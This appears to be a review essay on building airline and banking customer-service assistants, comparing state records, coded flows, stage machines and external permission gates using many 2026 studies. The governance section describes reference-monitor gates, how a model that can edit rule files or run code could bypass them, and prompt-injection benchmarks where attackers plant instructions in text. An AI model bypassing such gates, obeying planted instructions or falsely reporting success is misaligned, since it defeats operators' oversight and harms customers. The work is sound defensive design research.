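|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.8% | 27.2% | 100% |
| Model writes a full record, no examples | 35.3% | 32.8% | 50.3% |
| Model writes a full record, ten examples | 39.3% | 36.3% | 52.3% |
| Separate state tracker | 54.9% | 37.2% | 65.4% |
| Controller | 62.1% | 37.1% | 96.5% |
| Query built from the true state | 98.3% | 42.3% | not applicable |

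The controller nearly doubled the share of exact queries and increased the number of tasks the model completed by about a third. The full records spoiled between a third and a half of the queries the model had already got right, and the controller spoiled far fewer. Yet the separate tracker completed just as many tasks as the controller did. These results support correcting a model's actions selectively, but they don't show that an explicit record leads to worse outcomes.

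The last row shows the most that better state tracking could have helped. Even with queries built from the true state, the models completed only 42.3% of tasks, so most of the remaining failures had other causes. The controller achieved about two thirds of the improvement possible from better state tracking.

This approach still has some of the requirements of a traditional tracker. Somebody has to define the slots and label conversations to train the readout, and the code needs a list of possible values from the database. The readout also needs access to the numbers inside the network. A company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have that access, but it can still give the model an explicit record.

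### Whether a model obeys the record

The models in that study are old and mostly small by current standards. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested whether seven newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept following a standing instruction, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, as the conversation moved on. Six of the seven succeeded in at least 90% of tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62%. After each failure, the researchers asked the model in a copy of the conversation what the instruction was. In 70 of 79 cases (88.6%), it could still state the rule it had just broken, which looks much like a deployment failure. The exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern, because Gemini alone accounts for 47 of the 79 failures and some scores differ between the paper's tables. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, scores 98.4% overall in one and averages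 89% across categories in another.

One remedy is to show the model the record at every turn. Zhu and Yuan found that repeating the instruction before each reply recovered 62% of the lost compliance. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model procurement projects in which users requested steps out of order, cancelled some and asked for others again. With only the transcript, the model completed 38% of the projects without a mistake. Adding an accurate checklist raised this to 55%. The model completed 84% when code worked out what the record implied and told it, for example, that a step was already done, and 98% when code also blocked actions that contradicted the record. The model wasn't reasoning before each turn in these runs, and the differences shrank when it did. Still, a correct record has a limited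 effect if the model can ignore it.

Having the model write the record itself can make it perform worse. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to list the user's current instructions before each answer. The list was correct 0.3% of the time, and the share of conversations the model completed without a mistake fell from 27.5% to 8.8%. On familiar types of instruction, a trained version of the model wrote a correct list at 92% of turns, but it followed instructions the user had withdrawn more than twice as often as the untrained model. That rate fell below the untrained model's only after further training on examples of this mistake. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a ledger the model wrote itself worked better than the accurate checklist they gave it, at least when the model answered without reasoning. Their ledger only marked steps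 as done, cancelled or still to do, so it was much simpler to keep up to date.

Varshney and Yadav also tried giving the untrained model a perfect record. When the record listed only the instructions still in force, the model followed withdrawn ones 14.8% of the time. When it also listed the withdrawn ones, under a heading with an instruction not to follow them, the rate was 38.0%. The trace should keep old values because an engineer may need to see which ones the assistant was using at an earlier turn, but the copy given to the model should probably leave them out.

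### Entries that are wrong, missing or too definite

When a model does follow the record, errors in the record are dangerous. In another of Zhu and Yuan's tests, the user changed an instruction but the record still held the old version. The models followed the old version in 74.3% of cases. With an updated record, they never followed it.

One defence is to check the entry against earlier turns. *AVERT* (2026) does this for spoken conversations. In one case, it restored "Cambridge" after the record had drifted to "Melbourne", because 32 of 34 past turns supported Cambridge. The relative improvement grew from 0.6% in the first five turns to 19.4% after the thirtieth, as more evidence built up. The belief update relies on the same principle, which is wrong for a user who has just changed their mind, so a tracker also has to recognise phrases such as "actually, make that Melbourne".

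Checking helps less when the mistake began as a guess. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini 2.5 models writing, planning and coding tasks that started with an ambiguous request and became clear later. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 54.2% of the time when it had all the information at the start, and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 62.3% and 45.7%. The researchers acknowledge that the order of the messages may also have affected the models in other ways. They argue that summaries and single-value records can make this problem worse by turning an open question into a settled entry. They say a record should mark each assumption as tentative, confirmed, unresolved or invalidated. These labels are much cruder than probabilities, but a developer can use them without estimating any numbers. For example, the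 airline's code could refuse to cancel a flight while the date is only tentative.

Labels can't help with a detail that has no slot. The Denver customer might add that the refund has to arrive before the rent is due, or that a relative on the same booking still wants to travel. The airline may not have foreseen either. The second remark changes which ticket the assistant should cancel, so an assistant that acts only on its slots could cancel both. If the model's input also includes the transcript, as in Bocklisch and colleagues' system, the model may pick up such details. A developer could also add a free-text slot for other details, although code can't do much with free text except pass it to a model or a person.

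### Claimed and verified entries

The Denver customer's insurance raises a different problem, because the assistant can understand the message perfectly and still store the claim as a fact.

Probabilities don't solve this on their own. Young and colleagues see an advantage in the belief update because a user who repeats something often enough will eventually be understood. That is right for a question like Austin or Boston, where the user is the authority on the answer. If the Denver customer mentions insurance three times, the assistant can be more confident that it heard correctly, but it has learned very little more about the booking. A customer who is mistaken, or who badly wants a refund, might repeat the claim just as often.

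The record therefore needs separate entries for what the customer claims and what the airline has verified, each with its source:

```
insurance_claimed:   yes   (customer, message 1)
insurance_verified:  no    (booking record, after message 2)
```

The code that decides whether to cancel should read only the second entry. The assistant can use both entries in its reply, explaining that the booking shows no insurance and asking whether the customer bought it under a different reservation. Before the lookup, the second entry should be "unknown", because there is no evidence yet for "yes" or "no".

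Separate names for the claimed and verified slots won't help if the model can fill in both. A command such as `SetSlot(insurance_verified, true)` would be valid and would again record the claim as fact. Only the code that reads the booking record should be able to write the verified entry. Zhang and colleagues apply the same rule to finished work. Their record marks a step as done only when it has a valid receipt for the action, regardless of whether the model says it has completed the step.

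A verified entry can also go out of date. *Voice Agents* recommends recording where stored information came from, whose it is and what period it applies to. If the customer adds insurance on the airline's website during the conversation, a stored "no" for insurance that was correct when the assistant looked it up is now wrong. The assistant should reread the booking record immediately before any write action that depends on it.

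## Action: who decides the next step, the program or the model

Once an assistant has understood a request, one part can choose the next step and another can carry it out. Ordinary software runs every tool call, so code cancels a flight whether the decision to cancel came from code or from a language model.

In *GraphFlow* (2026), the model picks a workflow diagram from a library or drafts a new one, fills in the details and starts it. The software then follows the diagram, calling a model only where the diagram includes a step for one. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), one part of the system picks the right procedure for a customer's request, and a separate model works through it, choosing its own tool calls as it goes.

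*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to fix the order of steps in advance when they know the task's structure, and to let a model decide only when the task needs open-ended choices. Customer service falls between these cases. An airline, for example, knows its cancellation rules but not what a customer will say next.

### Coded flows

In a coded flow, a program fixes the order of the steps and the model only fills in details, such as the meaning of a message or the wording of a reply. Rasa's flows work this way. A flow for the Denver customer, who has not yet started the trip, might look like this:

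```
booking = look_up(customer, "Denver", "Friday")
if booking.under_24_hours_old or booking.airline_cancelled or booking.business_class:
    confirm_then_cancel(booking)
elif booking.insured and reason_is_covered(message):   # the model judges this
    confirm_then_cancel(booking)
else:
    write_refusal(booking)                             # the model words this
```

The code finds a three-week-old economy ticket without insurance and goes to the last branch, which refuses the cancellation. The model chooses how to word the refusal but can't cancel the booking instead. It would affect the outcome only if the booking were insured, when it would judge whether the insurance covered the customer's reason.

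The usual alternative is to write the rules into the model's instructions. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) objects that a model samples each decision, so it follows a written rule only with some probability. It also argues that beyond a certain point, extra rules compete for the model's attention and make its behaviour harder to predict.

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested coded flows at Alibaba on 1,000 travel-planning requests. A plan had to meet the user's explicit demands, such as a budget, and unstated common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. The code kept a list of the restaurants already in the plan and offered Claude Sonnet 4 only the others. The coded flow satisfied every rule in 35.56% of plans, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a system of several agents using the same model.

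To check whether the coded flow won only because its developers had given it more rules, Qiu and colleagues gave the other systems the same rules as text and reran 100 of the tasks. The coded flow scored 37.20 and ATLAS 24.50, which suggests that enforcing a rule in code has a benefit beyond supplying it as text. The scores are hard to interpret because the paper describes them as the average share of rules satisfied, but on the full test that average was about 71 for the coded flow and 64 for ATLAS.

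The paper also reports that the coded flow broke common-sense rules 11 times, compared with 275 for ATLAS. The count of 11 must omit some violations, because more than 450 of the coded flow's 1,000 plans failed at least one common-sense rule. The coded flow did worse on users' explicit demands, with 336 violations to ATLAS's 265. A coded flow enforces only the rules its developers write into it, and these developers had concentrated on the unstated common-sense rules.

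The same company uses a coded flow to diagnose servers that run out of memory. One step copies the server's memory to a file, which briefly freezes the server. The developers added a check that the server has stopped serving users before this step runs. About six incidents a quarter had involved copying memory from a server still in use, and after the change there were none. These figures come from the company's operations, not a controlled experiment, but the result is plausible because the check is simple.

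Coded flows also use fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) puts token use per task at 10,000 to 50,000 when agents direct the work, 1,000 to 5,000 when code directs it and calls a model for particular steps, and zero when code does everything. The paper proposes letting agents work out how to do a task first, then extracting a coded flow from the traces of their work.

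Someone still has to decide what the flow should do. Qiu and colleagues report that over 90% of 53 workflows reached a working version within five rounds of discussion between a person and a model. Some of the rest had contradictory business rules, which the workflows' owners had to resolve before anyone could write the code. Coded flows also help less when the right procedure isn't known in advance. In simulated science experiments, the coded flow solved 56.7% of tasks and a model choosing its own steps solved 43.3%, but both failed at tasks on plant growth and genetics that required discovering something along the way.

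### Stages with their own instructions and tools

A stage-restricted agent leaves the model more freedom. Code tracks the current stage and gives the model only the instructions and tools for that stage. Within the stage, the model decides what to write, which tools to call and in what order.

Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, define this formally. In slightly simplified notation:

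$$\phi_{t+1} = \delta(\phi_t, s_t), \qquad a_t \sim M(\,\cdot \mid \iota_{\phi_t}, h_t), \qquad a_t \in A_{\phi_t}$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the stage at turn $t$ and $s_t$ is the recorded state. The transition function $\delta$ is ordinary code that takes both and returns the next stage. The model $M$ reads the stage's instructions $\iota_{\phi_t}$ and the conversation so far, $h_t$, and then chooses the action $a_t$. $A_{\phi_t}$ is the set of actions the stage allows.

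For the airline, the stages might be:

| Stage | Tools the model can use | When code changes the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Look up customer | Once it has a valid user ID |
| Find booking | Look up reservations | Once the customer has picked one |
| Check | Look up flight status | To "Cancel" if the record meets the policy, otherwise to "Explain" |
| Cancel | Cancel reservation | After the cancellation |
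| Explain | None | When the customer raises something else |

Because $\delta$ reads the booking record, the Denver customer would go from "Check" to "Explain" without the model ever having the cancellation tool.

Lim and colleagues point out that the restriction can't improve the model's best possible result, because the model could have chosen any of the allowed actions without it. The restriction helps only if the mistakes it prevents outweigh the useful actions it rules out. That depends on how often the model makes those mistakes, and two studies from 2026 came to opposite results.

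### JourneyBench

In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit. They work at Observe.AI, which supplies call-centre software, and built JourneyBench, a benchmark with 703 simulated conversations about online orders, loans and telecom services. Each domain's procedure is a graph in which code can decide the next stage from a tool's response, for example by testing whether `riskLevel == 'acceptable'`.

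One study compared two assistants. The first had all the tools and the whole procedure in its instructions, with the branches written as if-then statements. The second was a state machine that swapped in new instructions and tools at each stage. A conversation scored zero if the assistant missed a tool call, added one or made the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, its score was the share of inputs to those calls that were correct.

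The state machine raised GPT-4o's average from 0.564 to 0.717. The much smaller GPT-4o mini reached 0.649 with the state machine, more than GPT-4o without it. Breaking the scores down by type of conversation shows where the gain came from:

| Model and design | Everything works | A tool fails | Customer lacks information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole procedure | 0.871 | 0.511 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4o, state machine | 0.873 | 0.857 | 0.530 |
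| Claude 3.5 Haiku, whole procedure | 0.234 | 0.285 | 0.240 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, state machine | 0.504 | 0.776 | 0.453 |

GPT-4o barely improved when everything worked, because it already followed the procedure well. Its problem was continuing when it should have stopped. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the procedure less reliably and improved in all three columns.

In one conversation, the identity check fails because of a server error, and the customer asks whether there is an outage in the Downtown area. The assistant with the whole procedure looks it up and reports an outage. The state machine's assistant replies that it has no tool for that. Only the second response is correct under the benchmark's rules, because the procedure requires a successful identity check first. An identity check matters a great deal before a loan approval, but a telecom company might be willing to tell anyone about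 an outage. Balaji and colleagues take the correct sequence of calls from the same graph that the state machine runs, so their score measures how closely the assistant follows the procedure, not how much the customer got done.

Observe.AI also uses the state-machine design on more than 6,000 calls a day. This shows the design is practical, but the company doesn't report how a single model given the whole procedure would have handled the same calls.

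### A state machine that lowered success

Lim and colleagues tested five newer models on 97 tasks from the banking domain that Sierra added to its benchmark. A task takes 9.5 tool calls on average, and succeeds only if the assistant leaves the database correct and makes all the required changes. They compared three designs:

- The model alone had the bank's policy and all the tools.
- The second design added skill files, which are plain-language guides to the bank's procedures, to searching its documents and to talking with customers. The model could follow them in any order or ignore them.
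- The third was a state machine with seven main stages, from greeting to completion. It had a queue for the customer's requests, limits on retries, and a check that sent unverified customers back to the verification stage.

In half of the runs, the researchers gave the assistant exactly the documents it needed. In the other half, it had to search for them. The table gives the percentage of tasks each design completed.

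| Model | Alone, documents given | Skill files, documents given | State machine, documents given | Alone, search | Skill files, search | State machine, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 46.2 | 48.4 | 20.0 | 21.1 | 20.0 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 52.7 | 49.5 | 38.8 | 14.7 | 18.9 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.1 | 28.1 | 14.7 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
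| Qwen3.5-Flash | 20.8 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 9.4 |

When the assistant was given the documents, the state machine significantly lowered success for every model except Qwen3.5-Flash. When the assistant had to search, only DeepSeek-v4-Pro's drop was significant. The state machine also made the inputs to write actions less accurate in nine of the ten comparisons, by 35 percentage points for Haiku with the documents given. It usually cost more, too. With search, DeepSeek-v4-Pro's cost rose from 2.2 to 7.2 cents a task, partly because the stage rules triggered repeated calls.

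The skill files made write inputs more accurate in all ten comparisons, but their effect on task success depended on whether the model was given the documents or had to search for them. When it was given the documents, 85 tasks succeeded either only with the skill files or only without them, and 36 of those succeeded with the files. When it had to search, the figure was 37 of 59. Neither result is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is. Lim and colleagues conclude that written procedures help mainly by supplying information that the search failed to find.

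Each assistant attempted each task once, so small gaps mean little. Another table in the paper lists success rates of 12.6% for Haiku alone and 37.9% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash alone, with no explanation of why they differ from the figures above. The state machine's losses on the two DeepSeek models and Haiku are more convincing because they are large and were measured on the same tasks.

### Why the results differ

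Model strength can't be the whole explanation for these differences. The JourneyBench results fit the idea that newer models need less guidance, since the state machine helped GPT-4o only when something went wrong. But in the banking tests, it hurt performance as much for Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker models, as for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and hardly affected Qwen3.5-Flash, which was weaker still.

The two state machines also differed. In JourneyBench, the code contained the exact procedure for each task, and tool responses determined the next stage. A conversation needed only 3.3 tool calls on average. The banking state machine had only general stages and relied on rough rules for anything more specific. One rule put any request that mentioned a credit limit before any request that mentioned a dispute. This works for a customer who wants to file a new dispute, because the bank won't raise the limit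 while a dispute is pending, but a customer with an existing dispute needs the reverse order.

The benchmarks also use different scoring rules. An assistant that makes an extra lookup loses all its points in JourneyBench but none in the banking tasks. This favours a state machine in JourneyBench, because an assistant can't make an unnecessary call to a tool it doesn't have. The choice of measure can change results greatly. Laskar and colleagues had GPT-5.4 carry out 500 customer-support scenarios. It passed 90.6% of them when code checked that it had called the required tools, recovered from calls to unavailable ones and ended the conversation. Five language models that judged the full conversations passed 45.0% on average, with individual judges ranging from 33.8% to 58.6%.

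Access to information probably matters too. The banking state machine did less harm when the assistant had to search. Lim and colleagues suggest that its instructions then made up for some of what the model didn't know. But the models also completed far fewer tasks when they had to search, so there were fewer successes for the state machine to prevent.

A third study helps separate the effect of showing the model one step at a time from the effect of having code choose the step. In *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 either a whole procedure or one step at a time through LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. They tested three procedures, with 200 conversations per method for each. The model failed more often when given one step at a time, in 24% of travel bookings versus 11.5%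 with the whole procedure, 9% of technical-support calls versus 0.5%, and 17% of insurance claims versus 5%. The insurance procedure had 55 steps, so its length didn't overwhelm the model.

In the step-by-step version, a separate call to the model chose the next step whenever the procedure branched. Some wrong choices skipped whole phases of an insurance claim, and others made the conversation loop. The experiment is evidence against splitting up a procedure and having a model guess which step the conversation has reached. It doesn't test transitions that code can read from a tool's response. A Claude model also judged the conversations, which could have biased the results. When GPT-4.1 scored them again, it still rated the whole-procedure version higher on task success, accuracy and consistency, but rated the two versions almost the same on how natural the replies were. Showing the model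 the whole procedure cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much per conversation.

Together, the three studies suggest that stages help when the code contains the right procedure and has a reliable signal for when to move on, but do harm when the program relies on a model or a rough rule to guess the stage.

### Putting the condition on the action

A wrong guess about the stage can also make a safety rule fail. The banking state machine was supposed to stop the assistant from changing anything before verifying the customer's identity. When given the documents, DeepSeek-v4-Pro still broke this rule in 4.4% of tasks with the state machine and 4.3% without it. With search, DeepSeek-v4-Flash broke it more often with the state machine (9.5%) than without (2.1%).

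Lim and colleagues trace this to the placement of the check, which controlled movement between stages but not the write tools themselves. If the code misjudged the stage, the model could make a change without going through the check. The formal definition would rule this out if only one stage allowed write actions and no unverified customer could reach it, but the program evidently failed at least one of these conditions.

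The airline's stages could fail in a similar way. Suppose the Denver customer also has an insured flight to Chicago and a covered reason for cancelling it. The code checks the Chicago booking and moves to the "Cancel" stage. The customer then writes, "And the Denver one, please." The model now has the cancellation tool, and if the code doesn't go back to the "Check" stage, the model can cancel the Denver flight too, even though the code checked only the Chicago booking.

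The airline can avoid this by putting the condition on the cancellation tool. Whenever the model calls the tool, code looks up the reservation and checks it against the policy. The Chicago call would run, and the Denver call would return a "no insurance" error, which the model could explain to the customer. The model can then plan the conversation freely, because enforcing the rule no longer depends on identifying the current stage.

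Lim and colleagues tried this with their identity rule. They removed the stages and had code intercept any write call that came before a successful identity check, replacing it with a request to verify the customer. They ran it on DeepSeek-v4-Pro with the documents given:

| Design | Tasks with an unauthorised write | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 4.3% | 46.2% | 0.9 cents |
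| State machine | 4.4% | 20.0% | 1.6 cents |
| Condition on the write tools | 0% | 49.0% | 2.2 cents |

None of the 467 write calls ran before verification, which the design guarantees if the code works. The assistant also completed about as many tasks as before, which is a more informative result. The test covered only one model, which had previously broken the rule in just four of 93 tasks. Haiku 4.5 would have been a harder test because it broke the rule in 41.7% of tasks when working alone with the documents given. Nobody knows how well it would recover from so many interceptions. Skill files cut its violation rate to 15.6% and the state machine cut it to 11.7%, but both also lowered its task success.

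Lim and colleagues count a transfer to a human agent as a write, so handing over a customer who can't prove their identity is a violation by their measure. A condition that used the same list of writes would block the handover, although such a customer may most need a person. The violation rates also depend on which model plays the customer. Qwen3.5-Flash broke the identity rule in 32.0% of tasks when GPT-4o mini played the customer and in 10.4% when DeepSeek-v4-Pro did.

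In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues had code refuse actions that violated the airline's policy. This raised a 235-billion-parameter model's success rate from 39% to 54%, but a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely violated the policy did not improve. On another benchmark, where the assistant had to recognise from free text when a step was due, enforcing that judgement made the smaller model perform worse than it did with the transcript alone. A condition on an action works best when code can check it using reliable data.

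Some rules require a sequence of events, such as getting the customer's confirmation before making a change. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Tool Interface Design*, build these sequences into the tools and let the model direct the rest of the conversation. The first call to change an order is a trial run, in which code checks the request and returns the details for the customer to confirm. A second call, marked as confirmed, makes the change. On the retail tasks of the original τ-bench, adding these small state machines and their accompanying instructions raised GPT-4o's success rate from 71.7% to 80.3%, and Llama 3.1 405B's from 62.3% to 77.9%. These are older models, but the result shows that a state machine can help without controlling the whole conversation.

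The weakness of this design is that the model itself marks the second call as confirmed, and it could do so after an ambiguous reply or without asking the customer at all. *StateGate* (2026) makes the general point that if the program relies on the agent's own report, a permitted move from one stage to the next doesn't prove that anyone completed the step in between. The airline can check insurance against the booking record, but the customer's yes exists only in the conversation. One solution is a confirmation button that sends the customer's answer and the reservation number straight to the code.

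## Governance: checking permissions outside the model

Lim and colleagues put an identity check on the write tools, and no unauthorised call got past it. The check follows an old idea from computer security called the reference monitor, a program that decides whether to allow each attempt to use a protected resource. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1972 planning study by James Anderson for the US Air Force as a source of the approach.

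A reference monitor has to check every access, and the software it checks must be unable to alter it. It should also be small enough for people to verify that it works. In an assistant, the software being checked is the language model. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the model may attempt any action, so their guarantee doesn't depend on why it proposed one.

These requirements rule out some common designs. If the airline's assistant can run its own code or contact the booking system directly, it can bypass a gate on the cancellation tool. If the assistant has a tool that can edit the file containing the rules, it can remove the gate. A language model that reviews each action can't serve as a reference monitor in this strict sense, because nobody can verify how it will respond to every input.

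### Allow, ask or deny

A gate for an assistant is a function with three possible results:

$$g(t, x, s, R) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{ask}, \text{deny}\}$$

Here $t$ is the tool the model requests, $x$ is the set of inputs it supplies, $s$ is the current state of the relevant records, and $R$ is the operator's rules. "Ask" holds the call until someone with the right authority approves it. Rules can conflict, so the developer also has to decide which one takes precedence. In Palumbo and colleagues' system, a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it, and a default applies when no rule covers the case.

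Suppose the model accepts the Denver customer's claim to have insurance and calls `cancel_reservation` with the customer's reservation number. The gate looks up the booking and finds that none of the policy's four grounds for cancelling applies. It returns "deny" with the reason, and the booking stays unchanged.

Other bookings would give other results:

| Booking and conversation | Result |
|---|---|
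| Economy, three weeks old, no insurance | Deny |
| Business class, customer has not confirmed the details | Ask the customer |
| Business class, customer has confirmed the details | Allow |
| Business class, customer has already flown the first leg | Deny |
| Insured economy ticket, customer wants to look after a sick parent | Ask a member of staff |

The two "ask" rows need answers from different people. A customer can confirm that they want to cancel, but can't decide whether the airline's insurance covers their reason for cancelling.

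### What four gates changed

The airline tools in τ²-bench don't enforce the policy, so violations are easy to miss. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78% of a small model's failures on the airline tasks left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. An operator who looked only for errors would miss these failures, and the assistant might tell the customer that everything had gone well.

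The researchers ran each of the 50 airline tasks five times with GPT-4o mini as the assistant and GPT-4.1 as the customer, and then did the same with four gates in place:

- The cancellation gate checked the fare, the time of booking, the insurance and whether the customer had already flown.
- The baggage gate blocked changes that charged the wrong amount or removed bags against the policy.
- The passenger gate blocked changes to the number of passengers.
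- The read-first gate blocked changes to any record the assistant hadn't looked up.

The gates used the same database as the assistant and had no access to the benchmark's answers. When a gate rejected a call, the model received the reason and could try something else.

With gates, success rose from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 to 21.2. In a repeat of the experiment with 15 new attempts per task, success rose by almost the same amount, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The assistant also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts with gates, compared with 8% without them.

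If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly on tasks where they blocked something. They did so on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, or 19.2 points before rounding. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points. Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks gives the total:

$$\frac{26}{50} \times 19.2 + \frac{24}{50} \times 5.0 \approx 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4$$

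About 10 of the 12.4 points therefore come from tasks where a gate intervened. The rest is probably chance, since the confidence interval for the other tasks (−5.0 to +14.2) includes zero.

The gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues audited these four and a fifth that they had left out of the main experiment, the gate for basic economy tickets. They counted a block as correct if the task's reference solution did not include the blocked call.

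| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read first | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. Code applies a rule the same way every time, even if the rule is bad.

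The paper credits the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement. It is the only gate whose removal lowered success, but the drop was only 2 points. Removing the passenger gate raised success by 4 points, even though that gate never wrongly blocked a call. Changes this small and inconsistent may be mostly noise. The audit is better evidence of which gates were accurate than of how much each one contributed.

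In one task that closely resembles the Denver case, the customer gives a false time to qualify for a cancellation that the policy forbids. With gates, the assistant handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, and without them in at most 1 of 16. Stating the rule more forcefully in the model's instructions probably wouldn't have fixed the failures without gates, because the model was wrong about the booking, not the rule. A gate can guarantee that a forbidden call won't run, but the model still has to work out what to do next. On another task, the model kept making calls that the gate rejected instead of finding a permitted alternative, and failed all five times.

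GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, also attempted forbidden changes. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of its 250 runs, and its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers didn't replicate this result, and the confidence interval for the increase starts at just 0.4 percentage points. GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks where the gates intervened, so a set of gates that suits one model may block too much for another.

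The retail tasks were different because the retail tools already reject many forbidden changes. Adding gates lowered success from 62.5% to 57.8% over 64 runs, a difference within chance, and a bug that blocked corrected retries explains most of the drop. An airline could likewise build the insurance check into its cancellation tool and get the same protection without a separate governance part, because the check would still run outside the model on every call.

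The benefit also depends on how often a task leads the model to break a rule. On eight tasks chosen because the model often broke rules on them, the gates raised success by 30 points. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy but tested them on the only tasks they had, so nobody knows how well the same gates would do on new ones. Some of the gain may come from the explanation the model receives with each rejection, whose effect they didn't test separately.

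### Writing rules in a policy language

Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates in Python, which can express almost any rule but is hard to analyse automatically. A policy language limits what a rule can contain, so software can check the rules for contradictions or gaps before the assistant goes live.

Progent, one such system, has rules about tool names and their inputs, such as a rule that allows payments only to certain accounts. According to *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), Progent's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the assistant reads. Hand-written rules reduced the attacks' success rate from 39.9% to zero. When a language model wrote new rules for each user request, 1.0% of attacks succeeded, and the assistant completed 76.3% of legitimate tasks, compared with 79.4% without Progent.

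Yu and colleagues got a less favourable result when they ran the automatic version on the banking tasks with a smaller model. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Two requests accounted for 12 of the 16 attacks that still succeeded. One of them asked the assistant to pay a bill "like last month" without naming an account, so a model writing rules from the request alone could not specify who should receive the money.

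AgentSpec attaches a rule to an event, such as an attempted tool call, and lets the rule's author write the condition in code. Its developers measured how well a language model could write such rules for agents that control physical devices. Yu and colleagues report that about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were flagged correctly (precision), and that the rules caught 71% of the actions they should have flagged (recall).

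Palumbo and colleagues use Datalog, a language of if-then rules about facts, in a system called FORGE. A simplified version of one of its airline rules is:

```
Deny(a) :-
    is_tool(a, "cancel_reservation"),
    res_id = tool_arg(a, "reservation_id"),
    not CancellationAllowedFor(res_id).
```

The rule denies action `a` if all three conditions after the arrow hold. Other rules define when `CancellationAllowedFor` is true. FORGE also records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action, so a rule can depend on what happened earlier. In one demonstration, it stopped a coding assistant from publishing its changes until security scans had covered every recent edit. In another, agents looking for drug side effects needed a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs with written instructions alone, and none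 with FORGE. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested three stronger models on τ²-bench, with four attempts at each of the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Airline, no gate | Airline, FORGE | Retail, no gate | Retail, FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5 | 86.0 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
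| GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 77.5 | 82.9 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5 | 81.0 | 87.5 | 87.3 |

The average airline score rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. FORGE blocked an action in 33 of the 150 combinations of three models and 50 tasks. Success on those 33 rose by 31.1 points, which accounts for the whole average gain ($33/150 \times 31.1 \approx 6.8$ points). This matches the pattern Reddy and colleagues found, with different rules and better models. The retail gain was again small. Gemini didn't benefit on the airline tasks, and the share it completed on all four attempts fell from 76% to 68%.

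FORGE's checks added less than 7% to running time and less than 4% to the cost of calling the models. Half of its decisions took less than a millisecond.

### Compiling a written policy into rules

Most companies already have a written policy, so they could save work by having a language model turn it into rules. Yu and colleagues built a compiler, NOMOS, that does this once for each version of the policy. A person first prepares a list of conditions that code can evaluate, such as whether a ticket is basic economy. The model then reads each clause and chooses a condition from the list and the tools it applies to. The compiler repeats this step five times and keeps the rules that appear in most attempts.

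Many of the model's proposals were unusable. The retail policy requires the assistant to authenticate a customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no customer could have been authenticated. Another rule would have required the customer's approval to check a flight's status.

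Ordinary code can find these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and the inputs they accept. It repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. After the compiler also removed duplicates, 79 airline proposals became 10 rules and 53 retail proposals became 5. In a separate test with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

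The main test used a 26-billion-parameter model as the assistant. Yu and colleagues counted violations using a separate set of rules they had written by hand, so that the gate was not judged by its own rules.

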